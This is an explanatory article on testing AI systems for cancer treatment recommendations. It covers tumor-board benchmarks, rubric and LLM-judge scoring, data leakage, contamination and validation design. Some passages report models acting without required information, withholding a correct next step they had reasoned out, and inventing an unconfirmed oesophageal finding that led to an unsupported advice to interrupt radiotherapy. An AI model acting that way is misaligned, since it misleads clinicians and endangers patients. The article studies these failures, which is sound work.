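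Recorded meetings also preserve the discussion between specialists. To build OpenTumorBoard, Li and colleagues searched YouTube for videos over twelve minutes long with "tumor board" in the title. They compare it with MTBBench, an earlier benchmark of 66 cases that also combines several types of patient data. MTBBench's developers wrote its questions from case descriptions, whereas OpenTumorBoard uses questions that specialists asked each other. Boards that post their meetings online may choose unusually instructive cases.

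### Stopping the record at the decision

A question about Anna's first treatment should contain only what her board knew on the day it met. If the record also mentions a scan after four cycles of FOLFOX, it gives the model the answer.

NPC-RubricBench uses at most one decision point per patient in each of six phases of care, from the first tests to follow-up. It leaves out everything recorded after each decision point, so the record for the treatment question ends just before treatment begins. It also replaces calendar dates with the number of days since the first record.

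A recorded meeting is harder to cut because a presenter may mention in passing what happened next. Li and colleagues relied entirely on language models to judge whether the board could have known each statement when it made its decision. This test keeps a biopsy result the board already had, but removes the pathology from an operation it was about to approve. It also removes a remark that a drug "was initiated" if the board was still deciding whether to start it. In a first attempt, the model tended to rewrite passages instead of cutting them, so the team then allowed only deletions in the case summaries and slide captions.

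A case can also leave out information the model needs. In one meeting, the specialists dropped a plan to irradiate a man's prostate area again after the radiation oncologist pointed out that the area had already received 71.8 Gy. If a fact like that comes up only in the discussion, a model given only the summary and slides has no way to reach the board's conclusion.

### Writing the criteria

A treatment plan has many parts, so testers often break the reference answer into a list of criteria, called a *rubric*. NPC-RubricBench has about 19 criteria per decision point. For one patient, a scan showed that the tumour had reached the fat beside the throat but had not destroyed bone at the base of the skull. Based on these findings, one criterion requires the model to assign stage T2, the second of four levels of local spread. For the treatment decision, another requires it to recognise that the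 patient's cirrhosis makes chemotherapy riskier.

Three radiation oncologists wrote general templates for these criteria. A language model helped fill in each patient's details, and the oncologists reviewed the results. The criteria cover the decision itself, use of the evidence, judgement of the patient's current state, faithfulness to the record, and safety.

In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) tried a less labor-intensive method on 72 patients from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash each patient's case summary, the doctors' treatment decisions and access to search tools, and had it write 1,147 criteria in total. They gave the models under test only the case summary. This method bases the criteria on real decisions without taking much of an oncologist's time, but the criteria also reflect the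 clinic's habits. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also one of the models under test, which could give it an advantage.

The study's main addition is a comparison of models working alone, models that could search the web or medical literature, and models that directed a team of AI agents. Search tools and extra agents helped in some settings and hurt in others. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result, 0.594 out of 1, using agents it had created itself and a separate fact-checking agent.

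### Scoring by rule or by model

A program with fixed rules always gives the same answer the same score, and a tester can trace why. For the colorectal cases, ODBB's scorer works as follows:

1. It turns the reference treatment and the model's recommendation into two lists of drugs.
2. It calculates precision (P), the share of the model's drugs that are in the reference, and recall (R), the share of the reference drugs that the model named.
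3. It combines them into an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R).
4. It marks the answer correct if F1 is at least 0.67, the aim of treatment matches and no drug is contraindicated. Any other answer with an F1 above zero is "partial".

Suppose Anna's case were in the benchmark, with encorafenib, cetuximab and FOLFOX as the reference, and a model recommended encorafenib, cetuximab and FOLFIRI. If the scorer treats each chemotherapy combination as one item, as its published examples suggest, precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.667, just below the threshold. The model would therefore get "partial" for a treatment that ESMO recommends.

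*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by scoring a model's path through the NCCN decision tree separately from its final treatment. Thirteen oncologists traced 121 lung cancer patients through the tree, and a program compares the model's steps with theirs. A tester can then see whether a model went wrong at an early branch or only at the last one.

The same study tested whether agreement between a model's repeated answers, and between different models, can help identify correct recommendations. A classifier built largely on these signals reached an average AUROC of 0.804, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen correct recommendation as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 80% of the time. Such a classifier could help determine when a system should withhold advice.

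A language model used as a judge can recognise a correct answer however it is worded, but it can also make mistakes. For NPC-RubricBench, three physicians rated 108 responses without knowing which models had written them or how the judge had scored them. They agreed with the judge on 80.1% of criteria, almost as often as they agreed with each other (84.0%). On criteria about the patient's current state, both figures were about 69%. OpenAI made both the judge and the two highest-scoring models, which is a concern because a judge may give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own.

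### Why errors need types

A single "wrong" mark covers failures with very different consequences. A model that prescribes encorafenib before Anna's BRAF result arrives has made an unsafe commitment. One that never asks for the result has failed to request missing data. If the model has the result but recommends encorafenib without cetuximab, it has made an omission that can let the tumour cells reactivate their growth pathway.

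ODBB's scorer has 12 clinical failure labels and two technical ones. On guideline questions, GPT-5.5 acted too early or without required information in 20.6% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. Some of the answers counted as failures may have been reasonable, because the paper describes 920 of the questions as choices between permitted treatments but also counts them among those where the model should ask for more information before acting.

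Excessive caution is also an error. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but did not adopt it in its final answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated omissions from errors in each phase of care. The table gives the share of decision criteria affected by each, across all 30 models.

| Phase | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
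| First tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

When planning the first tests, models often left out hepatitis B screening or baseline hearing and dental checks. A checklist might prevent these omissions. It would do little for staging errors, because the models usually gave a stage but misread the anatomy or misapplied the rules.

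The Hyderabad mean did not show how serious the misses were, and an average can favour the more dangerous model. Suppose two models are tested on the same ten patients, with ten equally weighted criteria for each. Model A omits the date of the next scan for every patient, so it averages 90. Model B gives nine perfect answers, but for the tenth patient it recommends a drug that would probably kill her. If that answer fails only one criterion, Model B averages 99.

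Similarly, in the real results, Qwen3.6-27B Instruct averaged 95.1 out of 100 for safety on NPC-RubricBench's treatment questions but broke at least one safety criterion for 26.6% of patients. Each patient had about six safety criteria, so breaking one lowers that patient's score by about 17 points. When this happens for about a quarter of patients, the average falls by only four or five points.

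OpenTumorBoard's other task, in which a model answers one question put to a specialist, has the same problem. Gemma 4 31B and Ministral 3 14B scored nearly the same, 3.08 and 3.02 out of 5, but the judge found a critical error in 6.5% of Gemma's answers and 12.1% of Ministral's.

Negative points only partly separate dangerous responses from safe ones. Almeida and colleagues gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, then divided a response's total by the highest total it could have earned. Suppose the good features of a plan earn 10, 8 and 7 points, and recommending a contraindicated drug loses 10. A response with all three good features and the dangerous drug scores (25 − 10) / 25 = 0.6. A safe response that misses only the 10-point feature also scores 15 / 25 = 0.6. Testers should therefore report how many patients received at least one dangerous recommendation, alongside any average.

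### What the 42.1% means

The 42.1% figure covers 845 items that no model solved, but the scorer, a matching program, marked all nine models "incorrect" on only nine of them. On 481 others, it marked all nine "partial". Zhang, Li and colleagues reply that the partial answers were poor, with an average content score of 0.09 out of 1. But that score comes from the same program, so it cannot show whether the program was too strict.

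For guideline questions where the patient is ready for the next step, the program compares the words of the model's answer with those of the reference answer. The threshold for a match is an overlap of 0.35, so a correct answer in unusual words can fail to match.

Two oncologists checked the scorer on 225 items and agreed with 93.1% of its verdicts. That is good for a scorer, but a claim that none of nine models solved an item is unusually sensitive to occasional mistakes, because one missed correct answer makes it false. One of the oncologists disagreed with 9% of the "partial" verdicts, and according to the paper, the disagreements were on the boundary between "partial" and "correct". If such mistakes were random, 1 − 0.91⁹ = 57% of items with nine "partial" verdicts would contain at least one correct answer. The real share is probably lower, because scoring mistakes tend to cluster on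 the same items. The same oncologist also disagreed with 15% of the "correct" verdicts, so the scorer makes mistakes in both directions.

In a separate audit of the reference answers, two other oncologists examined 80 of the unsolved items without seeing any model's output. Both judged the reference answer wrong for two items, and at least one judged it wrong for three. They could trace 76 of the 80 reference answers to the guideline.

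This is reassuring about the guideline questions but much less so about the published cases, because only three of the 80 audited items came from case reports, which supplied 278 of the 845 unsolved items. The audit also did not check whether the reference answer was the only acceptable one.

The results for the two parts of the benchmark are better read separately. Every model failed the same 35.7% of the guideline questions and the same 66.4% of the case-report items, but the second figure mostly measures how hard it is to guess what a doctor did for an unusual patient.

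On the guideline questions, the models had the most trouble moving between pathways. Of the questions that required sending a patient to another section of the same guideline, 77.2% were solved by no model, compared with 21.7% of those about choosing between treatments within a pathway. This could be a weakness in the models, but the researchers labelled six of the nine items that every model got wrong as having an "ambiguous routing target", so the questions may be at fault instead.

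The best single model solved 34.2% of all items, and 57.9% were solved by at least one of the nine models. The second figure overstates the benefit of pooling the models, because a hospital could reach it only if it knew which model to believe on each item.

### Why staging scores are so low

On NPC-RubricBench, the models' average scores for decisions ranged from 56.8 to 94.7 out of 100 in diagnosis and from 8.9 to 56.0 in staging. Part of this gap comes from differences between the questions. The diagnosis question follows the first useful pathology report, and for 133 of 179 patients the diagnosis was already confirmed. Staging requires a model to translate descriptions of scans into categories.

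The scoring widens the gap. A fulfilled criterion scores 1 point, a partly fulfilled one 0.5, an omission 0 and an error −0.5. Staging has four decision criteria per patient: the local tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N), distant spread (M) and the overall stage. If a model gets N and M right but T wrong, and therefore the overall stage wrong too, it scores (1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 4, or 25 out of 100. If it had left T and the overall stage blank, it would have scored 50.

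Penalising a confident mistake more than an omission is sensible, but it lowers scores most in the phase where models make errors instead of omissions. Across all models, answers at least partly met about 73% of the decision criteria in diagnosis and 49% in staging, a difference of roughly 25 percentage points. After half a point is subtracted for each error, the headline scores are about 66 and 25, a difference of 41 points. The models are worse at staging, but the headline scores make the difference look larger than it is.

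Some of the errors may also come from models using old staging rules. The prompt specified the ninth edition of the staging system, published in 2024, but did not include its text. A model trained mostly on older documents could easily have applied an earlier edition. Giving the models the current rules would test this.

GPT-5.1 scored 54.2 in staging and 94.3 in treatment. Staging mistakes could still do harm if one system handled the whole case, because a wrong stage might carry over into the treatment plan. That can't happen in the benchmark, where each question starts from the hospital's own record.

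### What 2.78 out of 5 means

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6 tied for the best score on OpenTumorBoard's main task. Each model received a case summary and slides, wrote an imaginary tumour board discussion and gave a conclusion. A judge then compared this conclusion with the real board's.

The scale starts at 1, so the average of 2.78 is about 45% of the way from the bottom to the top. It falls between a 2, which means that the patient's overall course of treatment would be different, and a 3, which means that the plan's main direction matches but one substantial part differs. The average does not show how many plans would have been dangerous.

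The judge measures agreement with one board and is told not to use outside medical knowledge, so a useful extra test can lower the score if the board did not order it. The judge's instructions also conflict on uncertainty. Under one passage, uncertainty that the board did not have counts as a change to the plan, while under another, acknowledged uncertainty never affects the score. A model that acknowledges uncertainty could therefore gain or lose marks depending on which passage the judge follows.

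Li and colleagues leave it to future work to check the judge against clinicians. Until someone does, differences as small as the one between Qwen3.8-Max (2.57) and Claude Opus 5 (2.53) mean little. Qwen3.8-Max also belongs to the same model family as the judge.

Doctors audited the extracted material for 15 cases and, after settling disagreements, gave every case summary and board conclusion the top rating. The references are therefore probably faithful to the meetings, but 15 successes out of 15 would still be plausible if 18% of the references were faulty. The audit did not cover the judge's scores.

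The models also received different inputs. DeepSeek's models received only one-line captions of the slides, while most others received the slides themselves. The lower scores of DeepSeek's models on this task may partly reflect this missing information.

### When models have already seen the cases

*Contamination* happens when a model's training data includes the test cases or their answers. The model can then score well through memorization, and will do worse on new patients.

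OpenTumorBoard's videos are public, so models may have trained on them. A model that did could use information about later events even though they were removed from the case summary. Li and colleagues report no test of whether the models had trained on the videos or their transcripts. If some had, 2.78 would overestimate performance on new cases, so contamination cannot explain why the score is low.

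ODBB has a similar problem because its colorectal cases come from published articles. Its questions and answers are now public too, so later models may train on them directly. NPC-RubricBench uses private hospital records, which are less likely to be in a model's training data.

A tester can compare a model's scores on cases published before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop on the newer cases would suggest that the model had memorised older ones, if the two sets are about equally difficult. OpenTumorBoard's pipeline can add new videos, which makes this comparison practical. A hospital choosing a system is safer testing it on recent cases from its own unpublished records than on any public benchmark.

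### How the wording of a request changes the score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues worded each NPC-RubricBench question in three ways, keeping the patient records and criteria the same. The main version named the task, such as stating the patient's next treatment strategy. A broad version asked only for an assessment of the patient's situation and what to do next. A detailed version listed the parts the answer should cover, such as radiotherapy, chemotherapy and adjustments for other illnesses.

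| Change from the main version | Broad request | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in decision score | −10.48 points | +2.17 points |
| Models whose decision score rose | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The drop for the broad request is about as large as the gap between GPT-5.1 (85.6) and Gemini 3.1 (75.4) on the main version. Using different prompts for the two models could therefore erase the gap or double it.

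The effect depended on the task. With the broad request, decision scores fell in 88% of comparisons about first tests but stayed the same in 85% of those about diagnosis. Some of the points were lost because a sensible reply to a broad question doesn't have to cover everything that the criteria for a narrower one require.

With the detailed request, faithfulness to the record fell in 28 of the 30 models, and safety scores fell in 19. In one example, a model that had to address the grading of side effects added useful detail about a sore mouth, but also reported inflammation of the oesophagus that nobody had confirmed. It then recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether the treatment was still under way. Asking a model for every part of an answer can apparently lead it to fill in parts that the record does not support.

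A hospital should test the system with the requests its doctors will type, including short and vague ones. It should settle the wording before looking at the scores. Otherwise it may choose the prompt that happens to suit the test cases and overestimate how well the system will do on new cases.

### Which models the results describe

By December 2026, newer generations had superseded the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models behind the main results.

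| Company | ODBB | NPC-RubricBench | OpenTumorBoard | Newer generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 4 |

ODBB also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6-Plus, Minimax M2.7, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. The other two benchmarks tested more DeepSeek and Qwen models, along with several smaller medical models. The medical models included Baichuan-M2 and Lingshu in NPC-RubricBench, and MedGemma and Meditron3 in OpenTumorBoard. Medical training did not guarantee a good score. Three of the four medical models took the bottom three places on OpenTumorBoard's specialist questions.

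The scores in these papers are therefore out of date as a guide to what the best models can do. But a newer model is not necessarily better at a particular clinical task. On ODBB's guideline questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 23.0% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only 15.8%. The older model stopped to request more evidence 155 times, compared with four times for the newer one. A hospital that updates its model should rerun the whole test and compare the types of error as well as the total.

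## Holding out patients, hospitals and time periods

Developers test a model on a held-out cohort, a group of patients whose data they did not use to build or tune it. These patients may come from the same hospital as the development data, from another hospital or country, or from a later year, and each choice tests a different claim. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) recommends holding out whatever will be new when the model is in use.

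| Held out | Claim a good score supports | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random images or records | The model works on more data from patients it has already seen | Whether it works on new patients |
| Patients | It works on new patients at the same hospitals | Whether it depends on those hospitals' equipment and habits |
| Hospitals | It works at hospitals that supplied no data | Whether it works under another country's guidelines |
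| Countries | It works in another health system | Whether it works in a third one |
| A later period | It still works as care changes | Whether it works at other hospitals |

Baygin and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented data from 30 people, each with 20 short recordings of brain activity. A random split of the recordings gives an accuracy of 97.0%, because the model was trained on other recordings from the same people. Testing on people whose recordings were all left out of training gives 71.0%. Repeating the random split many times would make the estimate more stable but would not correct it. Training on a patient's earlier records is fine if the model will be used on that patient's later ones.

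With data from several hospitals, developers can train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on each. The number of hospitals then matters more than the number of images, because ten thousand images from three hospitals still provide only three tests of whether the model works at a new hospital. Baygin and colleagues therefore advise looking at each hospital's result separately.

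Holding out a whole country also changes the treatment guidelines and the available drugs. A model trained on American decisions could propose a regimen for Anna that a European tumor board would not normally choose.

Time matters because treatments change quickly. Training data from before the approval of Anna's combination would include few people who took it as a first treatment. *Three-dimensional multimodal fractal dynamics integrating spatial metabolism, cytoarchitecture, and perfusion* describes a model that predicts whether colorectal liver metastases have invaded small blood vessels. Researchers built it on 100 patients from 2020–2023 and tested it on 45 from 2024–2025. Between the two periods, the share of patients who had chemotherapy before surgery rose from 42.0% to 64.4%, but the model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.942 to 0.938. This is encouraging, but 45 patients give an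 imprecise estimate. The paper also presents the result as a sign that the model would work at other hospitals, but the test can't show this because it included no patients from them.

### The same patient on both sides

*Leakage* happens when a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. One biopsy can yield several slides, and software cuts each slide into thousands of small tiles. If a developer splits the data by tile or slide instead of by patient, pieces of the same tumour end up in both the training and the test data. The model can then score well by recognising the tumour.

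Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, looked for this problem in public tests where models answer questions about tissue slides. Many of these tests draw on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection that labels each slide with hospital and patient codes. By matching these codes, they found that one widely used training set contained 92.3% of the patients in one popular test, 100% of those in another, and 83.1% of those in its own companion test set.

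It is less certain how much testing on patients from the training data raises scores. One published model answered 71.8% of microscopy questions correctly for patients in its training data and 64.3% for other patients. But the second figure is nine correct answers out of 14, and one more would have raised it to 71.4%. In three other comparisons, scores were also higher for patients in the training data, by 3.4 to 6.3 percentage points. The paper calls the comparisons independent, although one of the groups contains another.

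Testers can easily check that no patient is on both sides of the split by comparing the patient identifiers on each side. A program can do this automatically, as in *Slice-level vs. volumetric radiomics for molecular subtyping of breast cancer*, which kept all the image slices from each patient together. If someone has removed or changed the identifiers, software that finds near-identical images can catch some of the duplicates.

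### Choosing features with the test patients included

In radiomics, software turns a scan into hundreds of measurements, and the developer keeps those that best predict the outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 measurements and none is related to survival. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will seem to predict it by chance. If the developer picks those 50 using all the patients before splitting the data, the same chance patterns will be present in the test patients, and a worthless model will look useful.

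*Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction* found that choosing features on the full data raised the AUROC for predicting death within a year by up to 0.223 in patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. In *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, correctly built models scored 0.62 and 0.64 on two datasets, and choosing features on the full data raised both scores to 0.77.

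Any step that learns from the data can leak in the same way, including filling in missing values, correcting for differences between scanners and choosing the cut-off for a positive result. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites a count of at least 294 papers with leakage across 17 scientific fields.

*Nested cross-validation* avoids the problem. The developer divides the patients into, say, five groups and sets one aside. They choose the features, settings and cut-offs using only the other four groups, which they split again to compare the options. They then score the resulting model once on the group they set aside. After doing this for each group in turn, they combine the five sets of predictions.

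A tester can check a finished pipeline by shuffling the outcomes among the patients and rerunning every step, including the choice of features. Shuffling removes any real link between the features and the outcomes, so the AUROC should average about 0.5 over many shuffles. If it is consistently higher, information about the test patients is reaching the model during training.

### Notes that give away the treatment

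The shuffling test does not catch notes that reveal the treatment, because shuffling also breaks the link between the notes and the treatment. Cutting the record at the decision is not enough either. If Anna's oncologist writes the day before the meeting that she has given Anna a leaflet about encorafenib, a model can match the board's decision by repeating the oncologist's plan. According to *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), filtering notes by date and removing obvious keywords can miss indirect clues like this.

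*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing the information that was visible when the query was made and freezing it. A scan done on Monday may have no report until Thursday, so the tester needs to know when each result became available, not just when the scan was done.

Testers can then look for the phrases that most influence the model's answer. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) applies this approach to predicting when patients will leave hospital. For a treatment model, testers would remove phrases that state or hint at a plan and run the test again. If concordance falls sharply, the model was mostly repeating the doctor's plan. Some of these phrases would also be available in real use, so they are not always leakage strictly speaking, but a model that repeats the doctor's plan adds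 nothing to the decision.

### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Laboratories stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so a slide carries traces of where it came from. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can predict shorter survival by recognising that hospital's stain. The prediction will fail at a hospital where the stain is not linked to survival.

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) showed that these traces were strong enough in TCGA for a neural network to identify the hospital that had supplied a slide, with an AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancer types. Making the slides' colours more alike lowered the AUROC, but it stayed above 0.85.

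The team then trained models to predict 58 features of the patients and their tumours, and split the data in two ways. An ordinary split put patients from the same hospital in both training and test data. A *preserved-site* split kept each hospital's patients together, and a program grouped the hospitals so that each part of the data had a similar share of patients with the feature being predicted. Models could predict 56 of the features under the ordinary split. Under the preserved-site split, performance fell for 51 of these, and the models could no longer detect 20.

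In breast cancer, for example, the AUROC for predicting genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. For three-year progression-free survival in squamous lung cancer, it fell from 0.589 to 0.485. Features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable, as did BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer. Some of the drops in AUROC may reflect real differences between the hospitals' patients rather than differences in staining.

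Many newer tools start from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on unlabelled slides that turns each image into a list of numbers. Developers then train a smaller predictor on those numbers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found hospital traces in all ten models it examined, even though they had been trained on so many slides. It was easier to predict the hospital from the models' output than to predict the type of cancer.

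Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models on Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides. From the models' output, a simple classifier identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each hospital) of 0.91 to 1.00. It also distinguished tumour from normal tissue well, at 0.93 to 0.99. The researchers therefore measured which of the two had more influence on how similar the model considered two tiles. For each tile, they computed

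margin = (d_H − d_T) / (d_H + d_T)

Here d_T is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same tissue type from other hospitals, and d_H is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with a different tissue type from the same hospital. A negative margin means tiles from the same hospital resemble each other more than tiles of the same tissue do.

The median margin was negative for seven of the 20 models. Virchow2 tied for the highest median, yet 12.9% of its tiles had a margin of zero or below, as did 99.3% of Hibou-L's. A model trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median than 11 of the 20 pathology models. Results were better on two other collections, where at most one model had a negative median. Grisi and colleagues found that models with lower margins lost more accuracy when the researchers deliberately linked hospital with tissue type in the training data.

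Further training can reduce the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised a robustness index for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and brought the scores closer to 0.9. The index is the share of matches in tissue among each image's close neighbours that match it in either tissue or hospital, but not both. At 0.9, one in ten of these neighbours still matches in hospital. A higher index doesn't prove that a treatment predictor built on the model will work at a new hospital.

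Testers can check for hospital signatures by training a simple classifier to guess the hospital from the model's output. They can then compare the main score under an ordinary split and a preserved-site split. Separating patients alone is not enough. In one test that Zhang, Kang and colleagues examined, no patient was in both the training and test data, but every test patient came from a hospital that had supplied training data.

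### New patients, new drugs and new pairs

Programs that rank drugs mostly learn from cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories can keep growing indefinitely. Each measurement pairs one cell line with one drug. Holding out random pairs tests whether a model can predict the missing results for a patient whose cells a laboratory has already tested with some drugs. Holding out cell lines is the nearest equivalent to testing on new patients like Anna, and holding out drugs tests predictions for a new drug.

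The usual measure of a drug's effect is its IC50, the concentration that halves the cells' survival. Some drugs work at concentrations thousands of times lower than others, so a model can score well using only each drug's general potency. The table shows invented values of ln IC50, the natural logarithm of the IC50.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | −5 | 5 |
| Patient 2 | −4 | 4 |
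| Patient 3 | −3 | 3 |

A model that predicts each drug's average, −4 for A and 4 for B, is off by 1 in four of the six cells. Its squared errors add up to 4, while the squared distances from the overall mean of 0 add up to 100. Its R² is therefore 1 − 4/100 = 0.96, so it explains 96% of the variation even though it predicts the same value for every patient given the same drug. The table also doesn't show that A is the better treatment, because doctors may be able to give B safely at a much higher dose.

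*Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (Bernett, Iversen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in about 400,000 response curves from 886 cell lines and 545 drugs. Predicting each drug's average response explained 67.5% of the variation, and adding each cell line's average brought this to 73.6%. About half of the models tested did not do significantly better than these averages.

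They then subtracted both averages from the predictions and the real values, to see what the models had learned about particular cells and drugs. For unseen cell lines, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) explained 19% of the remaining variation, and DIPK, a more complex neural network, explained 11%. When they held out whole tissue types, every model explained less than 8%. For unseen drugs, no model significantly outperformed the averages.

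Scoring each drug separately removes differences in potency between drugs, but some cell lines are also more sensitive than others to drugs in general. In *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026), a predictor that used only each cell line's average sensitivity reached a correlation of 0.645 within drugs. The estimated ceiling, set by the noise in repeated measurements, was about 0.754. Knowing that Anna's cells die easily does not help her doctors choose between drugs, so a tester should subtract both the drug's average and the cell line's average, as Bernett and colleagues did.

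Bernett and colleagues also tried the models on samples from leukaemia patients and on breast tumours grown in mice. Performance fell further, although some models beat the averages on the breast tumours. The study included only three previously published models, so other designs might do better. However, *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (2025) tested six models on five laboratory datasets and also found that performance dropped substantially on datasets the models had not seen.

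### A model that worked in one trial and failed in others

A model can predict treatment outcomes for held-out patients in one trial and still fail in another trial. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) shows this using five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients. The models predict which patients will be in remission after four weeks.

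| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy (0.50 is chance) |
|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

When the researchers applied a model from one trial to another, it did significantly better than chance in only three of 20 pairings. Combining four trials did not help.

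Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the data may have lacked important information, or that outcomes may have depended on how each trial was run. Any of these could happen in oncology. But cancer models can use tumour mutations and scans, which may carry over between trials better than psychiatric symptom scores do, so accuracy may not drop by the same amount. Developers with data from several cancer trials can measure the drop by leaving out each trial in turn, training the model on the others and testing it on the one left out.

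### Locking the model before its final test

Even a well-chosen held-out cohort loses its value if developers repeatedly use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 patients and keeps the one that scores highest. If each version has a true accuracy of 70% and the versions make their mistakes independently, the highest score will be around 78%, with the extra 8 points due to luck.

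The following procedure prevents this:

1. Write down the claim and hold out the patients, hospitals or period that match it. Make the cohort large enough, since a score of 80% on 45 patients has a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 92%. Have someone outside the development team keep the data.
2. Check that no patient is on both sides and, if the claim is about new hospitals, that no hospital is either. Freeze each patient's record as it stood at the time of the decision.
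3. Develop the model on the remaining data, using nested cross-validation to compare options, and choose one final version.
4. Freeze everything that could change an answer, including the model version, image processing, prompt, reference documents, cut-offs and rules for missing data. If an outside company runs the model, get a fixed version that it will not update during the test.
5. Register the main measure, the simple baseline the model must beat and the score it needs to pass. Chekroud and colleagues registered their study design and outcome measure in 2016, before they had access to the trial data.
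6. Run the model once on the whole cohort and report every result, including cases where it gave no usable answer.
7. If the result leads to any change in the model, even a new cut-off, treat the cohort as development data and find new patients for the next final test.

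## Testing whether a model predicts benefit from a treatment

A model can forecast survival accurately at new hospitals and in later years without helping doctors choose a treatment. It may be purely *prognostic*, meaning that it predicts how a patient will fare whichever treatment she gets. A *predictive* model estimates how much more one treatment would help her than another.

A feature can be both prognostic and predictive. Anna's BRAF V600E mutation is associated with a poor outlook, but encorafenib also targets the mutated protein. The number of tumours in her liver may help forecast how long she will live, but gives her doctors no obvious reason to prefer one drug to another.

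### Why accurate survival forecasts are not enough

Suppose that 62 of every 100 patients would be relapse-free after five years with standard treatment alone, and 72 of every 100 if they also took a new drug. A model that ignores the treatment and gives every patient a 67% chance of being relapse-free is off by only five percentage points in each group, so it might well pass a test of its forecasts. But its forecasts imply that the drug has no effect, when the drug would prevent a relapse in 10 of every 100 patients over those five years.

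In *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices*, Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) built a simulated example in which an algorithm predicts survival well in both arms of a trial but cannot predict benefit. The predicted benefit is the difference between two survival forecasts, one for each arm. It is usually much smaller than either forecast, so errors that hardly affect the accuracy of the survival forecasts can be larger than the benefit. A tester therefore has to score the predicted benefit itself.

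### Equal relative benefit, unequal absolute benefit

Suppose a new drug has a hazard ratio of 0.70 for everyone, and a prognostic score sorts patients into high and low risk. If the hazard ratio stays constant over time, the share of patients who are event-free with the drug equals the event-free share without the drug, raised to the power 0.70.

| Group | Event-free at five years without the drug | With the drug | Gain | Patients treated per event avoided |
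|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 62% | 0.62^0.70 = 72% | 10 points | About 10 |
| Low risk | 82% | 0.82^0.70 = 87% | 5 points | About 20 |

The relative benefit is the same in both groups, but the absolute benefit is twice as large in the high-risk group because more of its patients would have had the event without treatment.

This can justify treating the groups differently if the drug also causes harm. For example, abiraterone stops the body and the tumour from making testosterone. According to the Institute of Cancer Research's *ASCO 2025* (2025), patients taking it need monitoring for high blood pressure and liver problems, and it slightly raises the risk of diabetes and heart attacks. Suppose 7 in 100 patients on a drug had a side effect they considered as bad as the event. The high-risk group in the table would still have a net benefit of about 3 patients in 100, while the low-risk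 group would have a net harm of 2 in 100.

A prognostic score can help doctors decide whether an extra treatment is worth its side effects. But if two drugs have similar side effects and one has a hazard ratio of 0.70 against the other for everyone, all patients should get the better drug, whatever their score.

*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (2005) distinguishes two kinds of interaction. In a *quantitative* interaction, the treatment helps every group but by different amounts. In a *qualitative* interaction, it helps one group and is useless or harmful in another. An interaction can also be present on one scale and absent on another. In the table, the hazard ratio is the same in both groups, but the absolute benefit differs by five points. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore needs to name the measure.

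### Using stored samples from a finished trial

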